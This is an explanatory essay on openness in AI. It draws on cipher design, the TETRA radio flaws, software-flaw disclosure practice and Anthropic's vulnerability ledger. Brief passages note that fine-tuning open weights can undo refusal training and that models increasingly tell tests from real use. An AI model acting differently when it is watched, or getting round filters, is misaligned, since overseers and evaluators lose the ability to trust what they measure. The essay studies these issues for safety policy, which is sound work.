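# Openness and AI safety: what published designs, explained outputs, software-flaw disclosure and nuclear treaties show

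## What openness means for an AI system, and the argument for it

Openness in artificial intelligence (AI) means that a developer lets outsiders see how it built a system, how the system behaves, or why it gave a particular answer. Many people argue that AI would be safer, and its makers easier to hold to account, if companies published more of this information. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) note in *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* that these calls come from regulators, researchers and users, and less from the companies that develop AI. Opponents usually reply that the same information helps criminals, hostile states and commercial rivals. The dispute is older than AI. Cryptographers, people who look for software flaws, and nuclear treaty negotiators have all had to decide what to show, to whom and when.

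### How developers make and serve a model

A large AI model consists mainly of a very long list of numbers called weights. Each weight sets the strength of one connection in a network of simple processing units, and together they determine the model's output for a given input. Developers set the weights by training the model on data, not by writing them by hand. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 experts, developers first collect and clean an enormous body of text, images or other data. In pre-training, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, software runs the data through the network and adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. In post-training, people rate the model's answers or write better ones, and further adjustments to the weights make the model more likely to give the kind of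 answer the raters preferred. Developers also train the model to refuse dangerous requests at this stage.

To turn the model into a product, the developer combines it with other software, such as a chat window, web search, and filters that block harmful inputs or outputs. ChatGPT, for example, is a system built around the model GPT-5. Most customers use such a system over the internet, an arrangement called hosted access. The customer never receives the model's weights, and the developer can watch for abuse, close accounts and change the system for everyone at once. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download and run on their own hardware.

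The difference matters for safeguards, the measures that stop a model from doing harm. Filters and account checks sit outside the weights, so a person who downloads the model can leave them out. Refusal training sits inside the weights, but anyone who holds the weights can train the model further. A small number of harmful examples is enough to undo the refusal training, according to Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a guide from the Chinese developer Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI. A developer can also open a closed model later, but it cannot take back the weights once it has released them.

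### What a developer can open, and to whom

Irene Solaiman, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, has described openness in AI as a scale, though people often talk about it as a choice between open and closed. As *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises it, the scale runs from fully closed, through staged release (access in steps, from a few users to everyone) and hosted access, to downloadable weights and finally full openness. The scale is still a simplification, because a developer can open several things independently.

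| What a developer can open | What an outsider can do with it | Who can make most use of it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Run, alter and probe the model without asking | Researchers and companies with enough hardware; attackers too |
| Code | Check how training works, and repeat it given the data | Researchers, rival developers |
| Training data | Look for bias, private records and copied works | Researchers, and people whose work or records it contains |
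| Methods | Judge whether the developer took sensible precautions | Researchers, regulators |
| Test results | Compare the developer's claims with measured behaviour | Regulators, customers, the press |
| Incident reports | Learn what went wrong in use, and whether it keeps happening | Regulators, other developers |
| Explanation of one output | Spot a mistake in a decision, or contest it | The user or other person whom the output affects |

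The developer can also choose a different audience for each row. It might publish test results to everybody, give chosen researchers a version with fewer filters, file incident reports with a regulator, and let an appointed inspector read secret material. Under this last arrangement, known as confidential access, the inspector reports only conclusions or an edited account. The last row of the table differs somewhat from the rest. Someone whose bank has refused them a loan learns almost nothing from a file of weights, and the explanation given to one customer is little help to a researcher looking for a pattern of unfair refusals.

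Anyone who accepts Meta's licence can download the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, but Meta has not published the text on which it trained the model. This partial openness is normal. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none with the account of training data that the Open Source Initiative, a standards body, requires before it will call a system open source. By contrast, a Swiss public consortium released its model's weights, data and training code together, and Ai2, an American research institute, announced a week of "fully open" releases in November 2026. The public and policymakers generally know little about how companies build, test or guard the most advanced models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* accepts that trade secrets are sometimes a legitimate reason for this, but notes that it hinders independent research.

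### The argument, premise by premise

The argument for openness depends on several steps, any of which can fail. Outsiders must be able to see the system, and some of them must have the skill and motive to examine it. They must then find its faults, and someone must be obliged to fix those faults or answer for them. Finally, people must trust the system according to how it performs.

One argument for openness is that it lets outsiders examine a model. A researcher who has the weights can study the model's internal workings and check its behaviour against the developer's claims in ways that a hosted service doesn't permit. But downloading the weights doesn't give a university the hardware to run them. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) estimates that Llama 3.1 405B needed eight to twelve Nvidia H100 chips, depending on numerical precision and input length. At early-2025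 prices, those chips cost $200,000 to $300,000, excluding servers. Renting costs less upfront, and small models run on a personal computer. The largest models are the hardest for outsiders to run, and they are also the ones that people most want outsiders to examine.

Outside scrutiny also requires people with the skill and motive to find flaws. Programmers say that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", and computer security gives people reasons to look: companies pay rewards for reported flaws, and academics build careers on papers that break things. The longer version of *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* cites a caution from the security writer Bruce Schneier that open code is safer only if people actually study it and developers promptly fix the flaws they find. AI researchers face further deterrents, because the terms of service of many prominent AI tools forbid or discourage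 the necessary probing, and some researchers have been told to redact parts of their findings.

There is good evidence that inspection finds faults, at least in computer security. Hall and colleagues give the example of anonymised data. Organisations published census records, Netflix viewing histories and students' records after removing the names, believing that this protected people. Around the 2000s, researchers showed that they could re-identify people in such data. Sceptics had voiced doubts for years, but organisations changed their practice only after researchers demonstrated working attacks, and they could not take back the data they had already published. It is less clear whether inspection works as well on AI models. Nobody can read a model's weights line by line as a programmer reads code, and scientists still have a poor understanding of how models work internally. Models have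 also become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, so an outsider may test for the right fault and still miss it.

If everyone can see a fault but nobody has to fix it, there is visibility without accountability. Accountability requires an identifiable party with a duty to respond, and someone else with the power to penalize a refusal. This is harder to achieve with open weights. A company that hosts its model can correct it for all users at once, whereas a correction to an open-weight model works only if the developers who built on it adopt it, as Tse and colleagues point out. It may also be unclear whom to tell about a fault. If a model repeats private passages from its training data, the model's maker, the owner of the data and the people described in it all have a stake, and they may want different things.

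Another argument for openness concerns trust. Hardly anyone who types a card number into a website has read about encryption, and Hall and colleagues argue that openness protects such people indirectly. Experts examine the design, standards bodies and regulators act on what the experts find, and the public relies on the outcome. This is plausible, but people can also come to trust a system because it looks open. Critics accuse some AI developers of "openwashing", using the term open source without following the practices behind it. Trust is a willingness to rely on a system, and it is deserved when the system does what people rely on it to do. Openness can rightly reduce trust, as it did when attacks on anonymised data left people with less confidence in anonymisation. A survey in which users said they trusted open models more would therefore be weak evidence for the argument on its own.

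### What secrecy does to the people who keep it

The premises concern what outsiders contribute, but Kantrowitz (1989), in *The Weapon of Openness*, was more interested in what happens to insiders when no one outside can see their work. Arthur Kantrowitz, an engineering professor and former chairman of the Avco-Everett Research Laboratory, wrote the essay about American military technology in the last years of the Cold War.

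On this account, large technical advances come from trying things and throwing out the errors. Ordinary errors cause no trouble, because people can correct them without embarrassing anyone powerful. Kantrowitz called an error "cherished" when an important person's money, prestige or political standing depends on it. In open science a critic can attack a cherished error in a journal, but inside a secret project the same disagreement becomes a political fight, usually conducted in scientific language, and the stronger faction wins.

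Secrecy also protects people who abuse it. Kantrowitz pointed to a 1982 executive order in which President Reagan forbade officials to use classification to hide lawbreaking or inefficiency, or to avoid embarrassment. He took the list as a sign of what classification could be used for. Staff who see colleagues hide things and get away with it learn to do the same, so the harm builds up over time. That would explain why secret projects can succeed in an emergency. The scientific organisations of the Second World War were new, and the people who joined them may not have tolerated such behaviour.

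Kantrowitz thought submarine positions and the designs of missile decoys should stay secret. He proposed running cheap, open research programmes alongside the secret ones, with cryptography as the model. Bobby Inman, a former director of the National Security Agency, had objected that a handful of academic mathematicians might alert other countries to weaknesses in their own codes. Kantrowitz answered that if open researchers could find what foreign secret agencies had missed, they could presumably find what the NSA had missed too.

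It is a good retort, but the essay offers few other cases, and Kantrowitz admitted that researchers start with a strong bias towards openness. The essay's weakest claim is that secrecy steadily corrodes an institution. Some secretive agencies and defence contractors have lasted for decades without obvious collapse, and private companies routinely develop products in secret. Unlike a classified programme, an AI company has customers, who will notice if its model writes bad code. They are much less likely to notice that the company rushed its safety tests, so a cherished error could survive longest in those tests.

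### Five questions about a disclosure

Attackers can read a publication too. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) examined when publishing AI research helps people who would misuse it more than it helps people who would prevent misuse. The background was OpenAI's decision in February 2019 to hold back the larger versions of GPT-2, a model that writes text, for fear that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and fake product reviews. The factors they list can be summarized as five questions.

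1. Would attackers get the knowledge anyway? They may discover it independently or pass it among themselves, and in that case publication adds less harm.
2. Can they use it? Some publications contain everything an attacker needs. Others are useless without money, equipment and further expertise.
3. Can defenders use it to find a remedy? A warning is worth little if they already knew of the danger, or if nobody has the time and means to work on it.
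4. Does an effective remedy exist?
5. How fast can the remedy spread?

Publication most helps people who are skilled enough to apply a result but not to discover it, a group that Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". Who falls into this group depends on what the researcher releases. A scientific insight helps strong teams that were already close to finding it, code helps weaker teams, and model weights help those who could not have paid for the training.

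Fields differ most in the remedies available to them. A software company can often write a patch within weeks and send it out by automatic update. In 2003 the researcher Matt Blaze published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its locks, and the only completely effective remedy was for each building to stop using a master-key system. Nuclear weapons have hardly any remedy, because the blueprint of a uranium centrifuge helps a country make a bomb but doesn't help anyone design a bunker.

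Shevlane and Dafoe thought that much misuse of AI resembled the locks more than the software. They cited criminals who faked a chief executive's voice over the telephone. The fraud exploited the way people recognise each other by voice, which no update will change. Software that detects artificial speech or text helps only up to a point, since attackers can train their own systems to evade it. They tentatively concluded that publication would make security worse in a significant fraction of AI cases. They did not consider the other benefits of open science, such as economic growth, in reaching this conclusion.

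This is why they warn about borrowing norms from other fields. Both sides in the GPT-2 dispute drew on software security. OpenAI described its staged release as an experiment in "responsible disclosure", the software term for telling the maker of a flawed product before telling the public. One of two master's students who rebuilt the model objected that software researchers often wait only about a month before going public. Such comparisons assume that a fix exists and will spread quickly, which someone would first have to show for AI.

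There is newer evidence on whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared benchmark scores and put the open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December 2026. Mozilla estimates a gap of roughly four months. If these estimates are right, a company that keeps its weights private holds a capability back for only months. The gap is short partly because developers keep releasing weights, and a short gap can make one more open release seem to carry little marginal risk, meaning harm beyond what people could already do without it. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this reasoning when it rests on the expectation that a rival will publish soon. They tell researchers to ask what decision they would want the whole field to adopt.

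Hall and colleagues, who work at New York University, take a more hopeful lesson from computer security. They grant that hiding a design can make an attacker's job harder, but they oppose relying on it. They trace this point to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even if its design is stolen. A flaw exists whether or not anyone publishes it, and an attacker may find it first. On misuse, the longer version of *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* compares AI with encrypted messaging. Criminals use encrypted messaging, but dissidents need it, and security researchers have overwhelmingly defended it. The paper also lists ways the comparison fails. A model's behaviour depends on training data that may be private, and if a developer publishes the measure that a system optimises, people can game it, a problem with no good parallel in security.

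Part of the disagreement comes from considering different problems. Hall and colleagues mostly consider defects, where a system fails to do what its maker promised and the maker can repair it once somebody points out the failure. Shevlane and Dafoe worry about systems that work. A model that imitates a voice perfectly has no bug to report, and everyone who answers a telephone would have to change their habits.

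## TETRA: secret radio ciphers that failed once outsiders studied them

Kerckhoffs's principle, that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy steals its design, was one of six requirements that Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist working in Paris, set out in 1883. Another makes this possible by requiring the secret to lie in a key that is short enough to memorise and that the correspondents can change whenever they like. An army that loses a key can pick a new one the same day, without having to invent a new method and teach it to everybody, as it would if the whole method were the secret.

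Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder applied the idea to computers in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), calling it "open design". They wrote that a protection mechanism should depend on keys or passwords, not on attackers' ignorance of how it works. Reviewers can then examine the mechanism without weakening it, and sceptical users can check for themselves that it is good enough. They added that nobody can realistically keep the design of a widely distributed product secret.

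### Getting the ciphers out of a radio

TETRA, short for Terrestrial Trunked Radio, is a standard for two-way radio that the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) issued in 1995. Police forces, armies, airports and railways in more than 100 countries use it. Power and gas companies also use it to send commands to remote equipment. ETSI published most of the standard but kept secret the ciphers, the procedures that scramble each transmission. There were originally four: TEA2 for European emergency services, TEA3 for emergency services elsewhere, and TEA1 and the little-used TEA4 for general commercial use. Manufacturers could see the ciphers only after signing a non-disclosure agreement, and had to build radios that resisted attempts to extract them.

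In 2021 three researchers at Midnight Blue, a Dutch security consultancy, set out to extract the secret ciphers from an ordinary Motorola radio. *All cops are broadcasting* (Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels, 2023) describes how they did it. A programming error in the radio's command interface let them run their own code on its main processor. From there they moved to a second processor, because nobody had configured the memory barriers between the two. The ciphers were in a protected area of the second processor, in a file encrypted with the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a public cipher. The researchers recovered the AES key without breaking AES itself, by repeatedly emptying parts of the chip's fast memory and comparing how long each decryption took. With the key they could open firmware files for TEA1, TEA2 and TEA3 that they had found online.

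### An 80-bit key with 32 bits of security

An attacker can always try every key. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys, so a key of *n* bits has 2^*n* possible values. TEA1 accepts an 80-bit key but first compresses it to 32 bits, and its output depends only on those 32 bits and a public counter. An attacker therefore needs to guess only the compressed key. At a billion guesses a second, trying every key of each length would take the following times.

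| Key length | Number of keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 32 bits | 4.3 billion | 4.3 seconds |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10^16 | 2.3 years |
| 80 bits | 1.2 × 10^24 | 38 million years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | about 10^22 years |

Compressing the key from 80 bits to 32 shortens the search by a factor of 2^48, or about 281 trillion. Meijer and colleagues needed 52 seconds for the search on a gaming graphics card, or roughly 83 million guesses a second. At that speed, an 80-bit search would take some 460 million years. The attacker only has to listen, and can decrypt old recordings as well as live traffic.

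The researchers called this a backdoor. Brian Murgatroyd, who chairs the ETSI committee responsible for TETRA, avoided the word in Zero Day's *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"*. He said that the cipher had to be weak to qualify for export, and that 32 bits had probably been enough 25 years earlier. Midnight Blue answered the second claim by running the attack on a laptop from 1998.

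According to the website Crypto Museum, one of TEA1's developers said the reduction was clearly visible in the specification. The manufacturers had the specification, but their customers could not see the reduction, and the advertised figure was 80 bits. Murgatroyd told Zero Day that customers had to make sure their radios were secure enough for them, then agreed that a private algorithm made this difficult.

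The secrecy probably did not keep attackers out. After Meijer and colleagues obtained the ciphers, they learned that researchers at Ruhr University Bochum already had TEA1 and TEA2 from an anonymous source. The Bochum group had found the same weakness and did not intend to publish it. Nobody has hard evidence that spies or criminals exploited the flaw, but listening to a radio leaves no trace, so the lack of evidence is not very reassuring.

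### A flaw in the part that ETSI had published

The other critical flaw had been in plain view. TETRA's ciphers generate a stream of bits, which the radio combines with the message. The stream must never repeat under the same key, because someone who can guess one message can read any other message that used the same stretch of stream. To avoid repeats, the cipher takes the network time as an input. Radios get the time from a broadcast that anyone can imitate, so an attacker with a false base station can turn a radio's clock back and make it reuse an old stretch of the stream. This attack works whichever cipher the network uses.

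All of this can be deduced from the public standard, yet nobody reported it for more than twenty years. Meijer and colleagues suspect that the secret ciphers discouraged researchers from studying the rest of the system. They have no direct evidence, but the explanation is plausible because outsiders could hardly get the equipment to try an attack.

Murgatroyd took some comfort from the finding, saying that every flaw except TEA1's lay in the protocol and not in the secret algorithms. He was only partly right, because the researchers also found weaknesses in how TETRA hides a radio's identity and how it authenticates a radio, and they say these became apparent only once they had the secret components. They broke one of the three ciphers they recovered, but found no serious weakness in TEA2.

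### What publication changed

Midnight Blue disclosed the flaws to the Dutch national cyber security centre in December 2021 and to the public in July and August 2023, a delay that gave manufacturers time to write patches. It agreed to withhold the identity-hiding algorithm until December 2023 and declined to release its attack code because others might abuse it. Manufacturers produced an update for the clock flaw. TEA1 could not be fixed because a corrected version would not work with existing radios. Operators can only switch to another cipher, which means updating or replacing every radio on the network.

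ETSI had meanwhile designed three new ciphers, TEA5, TEA6 and TEA7, and kept them secret too. Murgatroyd said governments had strongly recommended the secrecy. Asked why ETSI didn't publish the ciphers anyway, he answered, "I don't know." A few months later the committee changed its mind, and ETSI (2023) announced that it would release all seven ciphers because public scrutiny lets people find flaws before a cipher is in wide use. The details came out in 2024.

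The release helped settle a worry about TEA3. One of its lookup tables gives the same output for two different inputs, which is very unusual. A cryptographer had told Zero Day that it "absolutely reeks of a deliberate backdoor" and predicted a published attack within a year. Murgatroyd had asked British government cryptographers, who said it was harmless but did not explain why. Alich, Askeland and colleagues then analysed the cipher in *Cryptanalysis of TETRA Encryption Algorithms Episode 1* and found a second oddity, which is that the register holding the key splits into two halves, one of which feeds into the other. This would have given an attacker a shortcut for about 75% of keys if another of the cipher's inputs had been at least 32 bits long, but that input is 29 bits long. The researchers could not turn either oddity into a practical attack, so the British answer looks right so far,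 and other cryptographers can now check the reasons.

Openness did not strengthen the weak ciphers. Alich and colleagues note that TEA7, one of the new ciphers, has an effective key of only 56 bits. A buyer can now find that out before signing a contract.

More flaws came to light in 2025. Researchers had recommended end-to-end encryption, an optional extra layer between sender and receiver, as a remedy for TEA1. Midnight Blue extracted one such product from a Sepura radio and found a variant that cut its 128-bit key to 56 bits, according to Critical Comms' *Midnight Blue discovers more TETRA vulnerabilities* (2025). One machine making a billion guesses a second would need 2.3 years to try every 56-bit key, but a thousand such machines would need only 20 hours. Some networks also ran TEA3 alongside TEA1 for protection, but both ciphers used the same network key, so anyone who cracked TEA1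 could read the TEA3 traffic. ETSI's fix for the clock flaw also failed.

Kerckhoffs's other requirement was a changeable key. TETRA networks of one common type use a shared key that operators should change every few weeks, but Alich and colleagues write that many never do. In April 2026 a false alarm on the TETRA network of Taiwan's high-speed railway stopped four trains, and prosecutors later indicted a student, according to Focus Taiwan's *Student indicted over false alarm that halted high-speed rail trains* (2026). The Next Web reported that nobody appeared to have changed the keys since the line opened in 2007. It isn't clear that new keys would have stopped him. *男大生入侵高鐵無線電系統* (張, 2026) describes the indictment, in which prosecutors allege that a friend gave him a radio and the network's settings, and that he guessed the identity number he still needed.

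### The AES competition, and code that nobody reads

By contrast, the United States chose AES through a public contest. In 1997 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited cryptographers anywhere to propose a replacement for an older standard whose 56-bit key had become too short. Fifteen designs entered, all with public descriptions, and the competing teams spent the next few years attacking one another's work. NIST named five finalists in 1999 and in 2000 picked Rijndael, by the Belgians Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen. Nobody has since published a practical attack on the full cipher, though states do not publish all their cryptanalysis. ETSI's newer TETRA ciphers have Rijndael at their core.

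The comparison slightly overstates the benefits of open competition. Export rules forced the short key on TEA1, and an open contest under the same rules would also have produced a short key, though everyone would have known its length. The competition also gave many experts a motive to study the designs, which publication alone does not do. Only other members of the ETSI expert group that designed TEA1 reviewed it.

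Where that motive is missing, published code can go unread. Heartbleed is the standard example. OpenSSL is free software that a large share of the world's websites use for encryption. In 2012 its developers added code that lacked a length check, which let anyone on the internet read up to 64 kilobytes of a server's memory at a time. That memory could include passwords and private keys. The faulty code was public for two years before anyone reported it. Thousands of companies relied on OpenSSL, but each could leave the checking to the others, and the project had almost no paid staff. *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* cites a similar worry that the people who benefit from open-source software have too little incentive to maintain it.

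Defenders of openness reply that hiding OpenSSL's code would not have removed the bug. After researchers at Google and the Finnish company Codenomicon independently found it, anyone could inspect the repair, and large technology firms began paying for OpenSSL's upkeep. The bug was found after two years, while TEA1's customers waited a quarter-century to learn of its weakness. Two cases can't establish that open code is safer on average, but they suggest that a developer who publishes a design should also pay someone to attack it, especially since TETRA's public standard went unexamined for longer than OpenSSL did.

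### What would be the key in an AI system?

Kerckhoffs's principle works for a cipher because the cipher and the key are separate. A 128-bit key is a 16-byte random number that contains no information about how the cipher works, so reviewers can judge the cipher without seeing anybody's key. If a thief gets the key, the owner picks another and loses only the messages that the old one protected.

For a reviewer, a model's weights are the design rather than the key, so publishing only the network layout and training code would not be enough. Two models with the same layout can behave quite differently, so a reviewer who sees only the layout learns almost nothing about whether the model will, for example, help someone write malicious software. *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* also points out that an untrained model is not enough for analysing a system's properties. The weights are also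 the asset the developer paid for and the capability a thief wants. If they leak, the developer can spend months training new ones, but the stolen copy will still work as well as before.

So a company that keeps its weights private is not repeating ETSI's mistake merely by doing so. The principle doesn't require anyone to publish weights, and people who favour open-weight models have to argue from other benefits, such as research and competition. It does rule out any safeguard that works only while attackers don't know how it works. Several parts of an AI system can meet the principle's standard, some better than others.

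The lesson from TETRA applies best to the rules for access to AI models. A developer can publish who may use a model, how staff prove their identity and how many people must approve copying the weights. Only the passwords and cryptographic keys remain secret, and the developer can change those in minutes.

Filters fit less well. The developer can disclose what a filter is meant to block, how it was trained and how often it fails, while keeping its weights private and retraining them when somebody finds a way round. But a filter has nothing like the safety margin of an 80-bit key, and attackers learn a little from every refusal, so the secret becomes easier to work out with use. A filter that works only because nobody has guessed its list of banned words is in much the same position as TEA1. Monitoring is similar, in that a company can announce that it looks for customers who use its model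 to break into computers but keep secret the thresholds that trigger an investigation, provided it changes them from time to time.

Whether the principle supports publishing a training method depends on the method's purpose. Refusal training should hold up against people who know how the developer did it, and if it doesn't, having outside researchers discover that can only help. The principle gives no reason to publish a method for making models more capable, because such a method protects nothing. A developer also cannot replace the method once rivals have read it.

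## Coordinated disclosure of software flaws, and Anthropic's 2026 ledger

The Bochum researchers who found the weakness in TEA1 did not intend to publish it, while Midnight Blue told the Dutch authorities and waited about nineteen months before telling the public. Anyone who finds a flaw in ordinary software also has to decide whether and when to publish it, and researchers and software companies have argued over this for decades.

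A finder who stays silent gives attackers no help, but leaves users unaware that they are exposed if an attacker finds the flaw independently. Some finders tell only a chosen few, as Anthropic and OpenAI did with the encryption weaknesses they announced in December 2026. Under full disclosure, the finder publishes the flaw to everyone at once. Users can then protect themselves, perhaps by switching off the faulty feature, and embarrassment pushes the vendor (the company that makes the product) to release a fix quickly, but attackers learn of the flaw on the same day. Coordinated disclosure is a compromise in which the finder tells the vendor privately and publishes after a set time.

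Much of the dispute is about who sets that time. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used products, sets its own deadline. According to Google Project Zero (2019), its researchers had let vendors choose the date for more than a decade. Many fixes took over six months, and some never came. By July 2025 the team had reported 2,131 flaws under a 90-day deadline and had published 95 of them before a patch was available, so vendors had fixed 95.5% in time. That is a good record, but there is no comparison group, and the team mostly deals with companies that employ security staff.

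### One report, from discovery to publication

Suppose a researcher notices that a program misbehaves when it opens a certain kind of file. She confirms that an attacker could exploit this, then sends the vendor a description of the fault and the steps that reproduce it. The vendor's engineers check the report, write a patch, test that it breaks nothing else and release it. Users still have to install the patch. The flaw usually gets a CVE number, which identifies it in a public catalogue so that everyone can refer to it by the same name.

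From 2021 until November 2026, Project Zero followed a "90+30" rule. The vendor had 90 days to release a patch. If it met the deadline, the team published the technical details 30 days after the patch, to give users time to install it. If it missed the deadline, the team published on day 90, unless the vendor had promised a patch within another 14 days. Google made rare exceptions, such as allowing 216 days for Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in the processors of most computers.

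Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* (2025), a running public list, includes a flaw that the team reported to Apple on 30 October 2026. The list gives the product, macOS Frameworks, and the deadline, 28 January 2027. Under the 90+30 rule, if Apple had released a patch on 1 December, Project Zero would have published the details on 31 December. Without a patch, it would have published them on 28 January. If Apple had used the extra 14 days, it would have had until 11 February to release the patch, and Project Zero would have published the details by 27 February.

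Outsiders know about this report because Project Zero now publishes the vendor, the product and the dates, but no technical details, within about a week of reporting a flaw (Willis, 2025). The change was meant to help companies that build products from other companies' components. A chipmaker may finish a patch months before a phone maker passes it on to customers, and the phone maker may not know to ask for it. Willis argued that the notice would not help attackers, since everybody assumes that complex software has flaws. This is convincing for something as large as macOS, but less so for a small component, where the name alone narrows the search considerably.

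### Does disclosure speed up patches, or attacks?

Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, compared how quickly vendors patched flaws that were public and flaws that were still private. They used records from CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates flaw reports, and from the website SecurityFocus. Disclosure made vendors nearly two and a half times as likely to release an outstanding patch at any given moment. For example, if vendors had a 2% chance of patching a private flaw on any given day, they would have nearly a 5% chance once it was public, and half of such flaws would be patched within about two weeks instead of five.

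A simple plot of data from the same study seems to show the opposite, with vendors fixing privately reported flaws faster, as the blog The Shape of Code (2016) noted. But the plot, which covers flaws from 2001 to 2003, does not adjust for differences between the flaws. If researchers tend to report the most dangerous flaws privately, and vendors fix dangerous flaws first, then private reports will seem to produce faster fixes whatever the effect of publicity. Arora and colleagues' finding therefore depends on how well they adjusted for such differences.

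Mitra and Ransbotham (2015) used 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms to compare attacks on flaws that finders had disclosed fully with attacks on flaws that they had disclosed to vendors first. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, Bhattacharya's summary of the paper, dates the alerts to 2006 and 2007. After full disclosure, attacks started sooner and spread faster, but they also stopped sooner, and the total was about the same. On the LSE's business blog, the two researchers took the earlier end as a sign that firms had also put up defences sooner. They did not recommend either policy. Finders choose how to disclose, so the two groups of flaws may have differed in other ways too.

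A later study of 473 exploited flaws is less favourable to publicity. According to Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development*, Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute found that publishing attack code before a patch existed gave criminals a head start, and that companies did not respond more urgently. This need not contradict Arora and colleagues, because a public description of a flaw may still hurry the vendor, whereas ready-made attack code mostly helps people who could not have written it themselves.

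### What Anthropic's models found

All this research dates from when people found flaws slowly. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had kept from general release because of its hacking ability. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that within weeks the company and its partners had found more than ten thousand flaws they rated high or critical in severity. In May a congressman, Josh Gottheimer, argued that no contract should stop a partner from warning others of an urgent risk. Anthropic changed its policy that month amid such pressure, according to Quartz (2026).

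Partners mostly fix their own products quietly, so outsiders cannot check those results. Anthropic also scans open-source software and reports flaws to each project's maintainers, who are often volunteers. Anthropic (2026) gave these figures for 2 November 2026 on a public dashboard.

| Stage | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that the models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
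| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after that review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without it | 3,225 |
| Total reported, across 680 projects | 5,087 |
| Maintainer has replied | 3,635 |
| Maintainer has released a patch | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about 12% of the flaws reported to them. The figure is low partly because many reports were new. More than half entered Anthropic's public records after early September. But age can't be the whole explanation. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) lists 1,596 flaws that Anthropic had already reported by 22 May. Even if all 629 patches had fixed flaws in that first batch, about 60% of the batch would have remained unpatched after more than five months. Some of those reports were probably mistaken, because Anthropic had sent most of them unchecked at the maintainers'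 request. Anthropic also misses some patches that maintainers don't announce. Still, the patch rate is far below Project Zero's 95.5%.

### Proving later what was known earlier

Anthropic wants to be able to show that it knew of a flaw by a certain date, without telling attackers what the flaw is. To do this, it lists hash commitments in a public ledger. A hash function turns a text of any length into a number of fixed length, called a hash. Anthropic uses SHA3-512, a public standard whose output is 512 bits long. The same text always produces the same hash, and changing a single letter produces a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the text from its hash, or to find two texts with the same hash.

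Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains the procedure.

1. Anthropic writes a record of the finding in a fixed format. The record includes the project, the location of the flaw, a description, steps to reproduce it and severity ratings.
2. It computes the record's fingerprint and publishes only that and a date.
3. After telling the maintainer, it adds the status of the report and the severity ratings.
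4. When the disclosure period ends, it publishes the record. Anyone can compute the fingerprint again and compare it with the one in the ledger.

If Anthropic later changed a severity rating from "low" to "critical" to look more impressive, the fingerprints would no longer match. To cheat, it would have had to prepare two records with the same fingerprint in advance, which would take about 2^256 attempts by the best general method. Outsiders also can't learn what a record says from its fingerprint unless they can guess the text. If the record were as short as "flaw in curl", an attacker could compute fingerprints for a list of likely texts until one matched, but this would be hopeless for a record with several paragraphs of technical description.

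A matching fingerprint proves that Anthropic had the record when the fingerprint appeared in public. It does not prove that the flaw is real, or confirm the date printed beside the fingerprint. That date comes from Anthropic's own files and can be earlier than the fingerprint's public appearance. The gap could be months, because Anthropic had updated the ledger in bulk only twice by September (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*).

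The commitments did let outsiders check whether Anthropic kept to its own deadlines, because the company promises never to remove a fingerprint. In June, Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, counted ten findings that had passed the 90-day limit without publication and 168 more that would reach it within a month (*Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*). In November, Anthropic acknowledged that some serious flaws were overdue and gave their maintainers another 30 days. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, had complained in June that the company was withholding details and asking people to trust it. Hash commitments address only part of that complaint, because a fingerprint doesn't let anyone judge the findings while the details are withheld.

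### Why VulnCheck counted 217 fixes

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) put the number of fixes at 217, about a third of Anthropic's 629. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared the two numbers, which both come from Anthropic, and found that 217 is the number of ledger entries marked "fixed", while 629 is the number of reported flaws for which maintainers have released a patch, whether or not they replied to Anthropic. It isn't clear why the other 412 aren't marked "fixed". Anthropic's policy then was to wait 45 days after a patch before giving full details, so some entries may have been in that waiting period. Garrity had noticed a similar gap in September, with 421 patches on the dashboard and 202 in the ledger, and suspected careless record-keeping.

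The two sides also divide by different totals. VulnCheck divides its 217 fixes by all 37,966 possible flaws, which gives 0.6%. But Anthropic had reported fewer than one in seven of those flaws, and maintainers cannot patch a flaw that nobody has reported to them. The 0.6% therefore reflects Anthropic's backlog more than the maintainers' response, which the 12% measures better.

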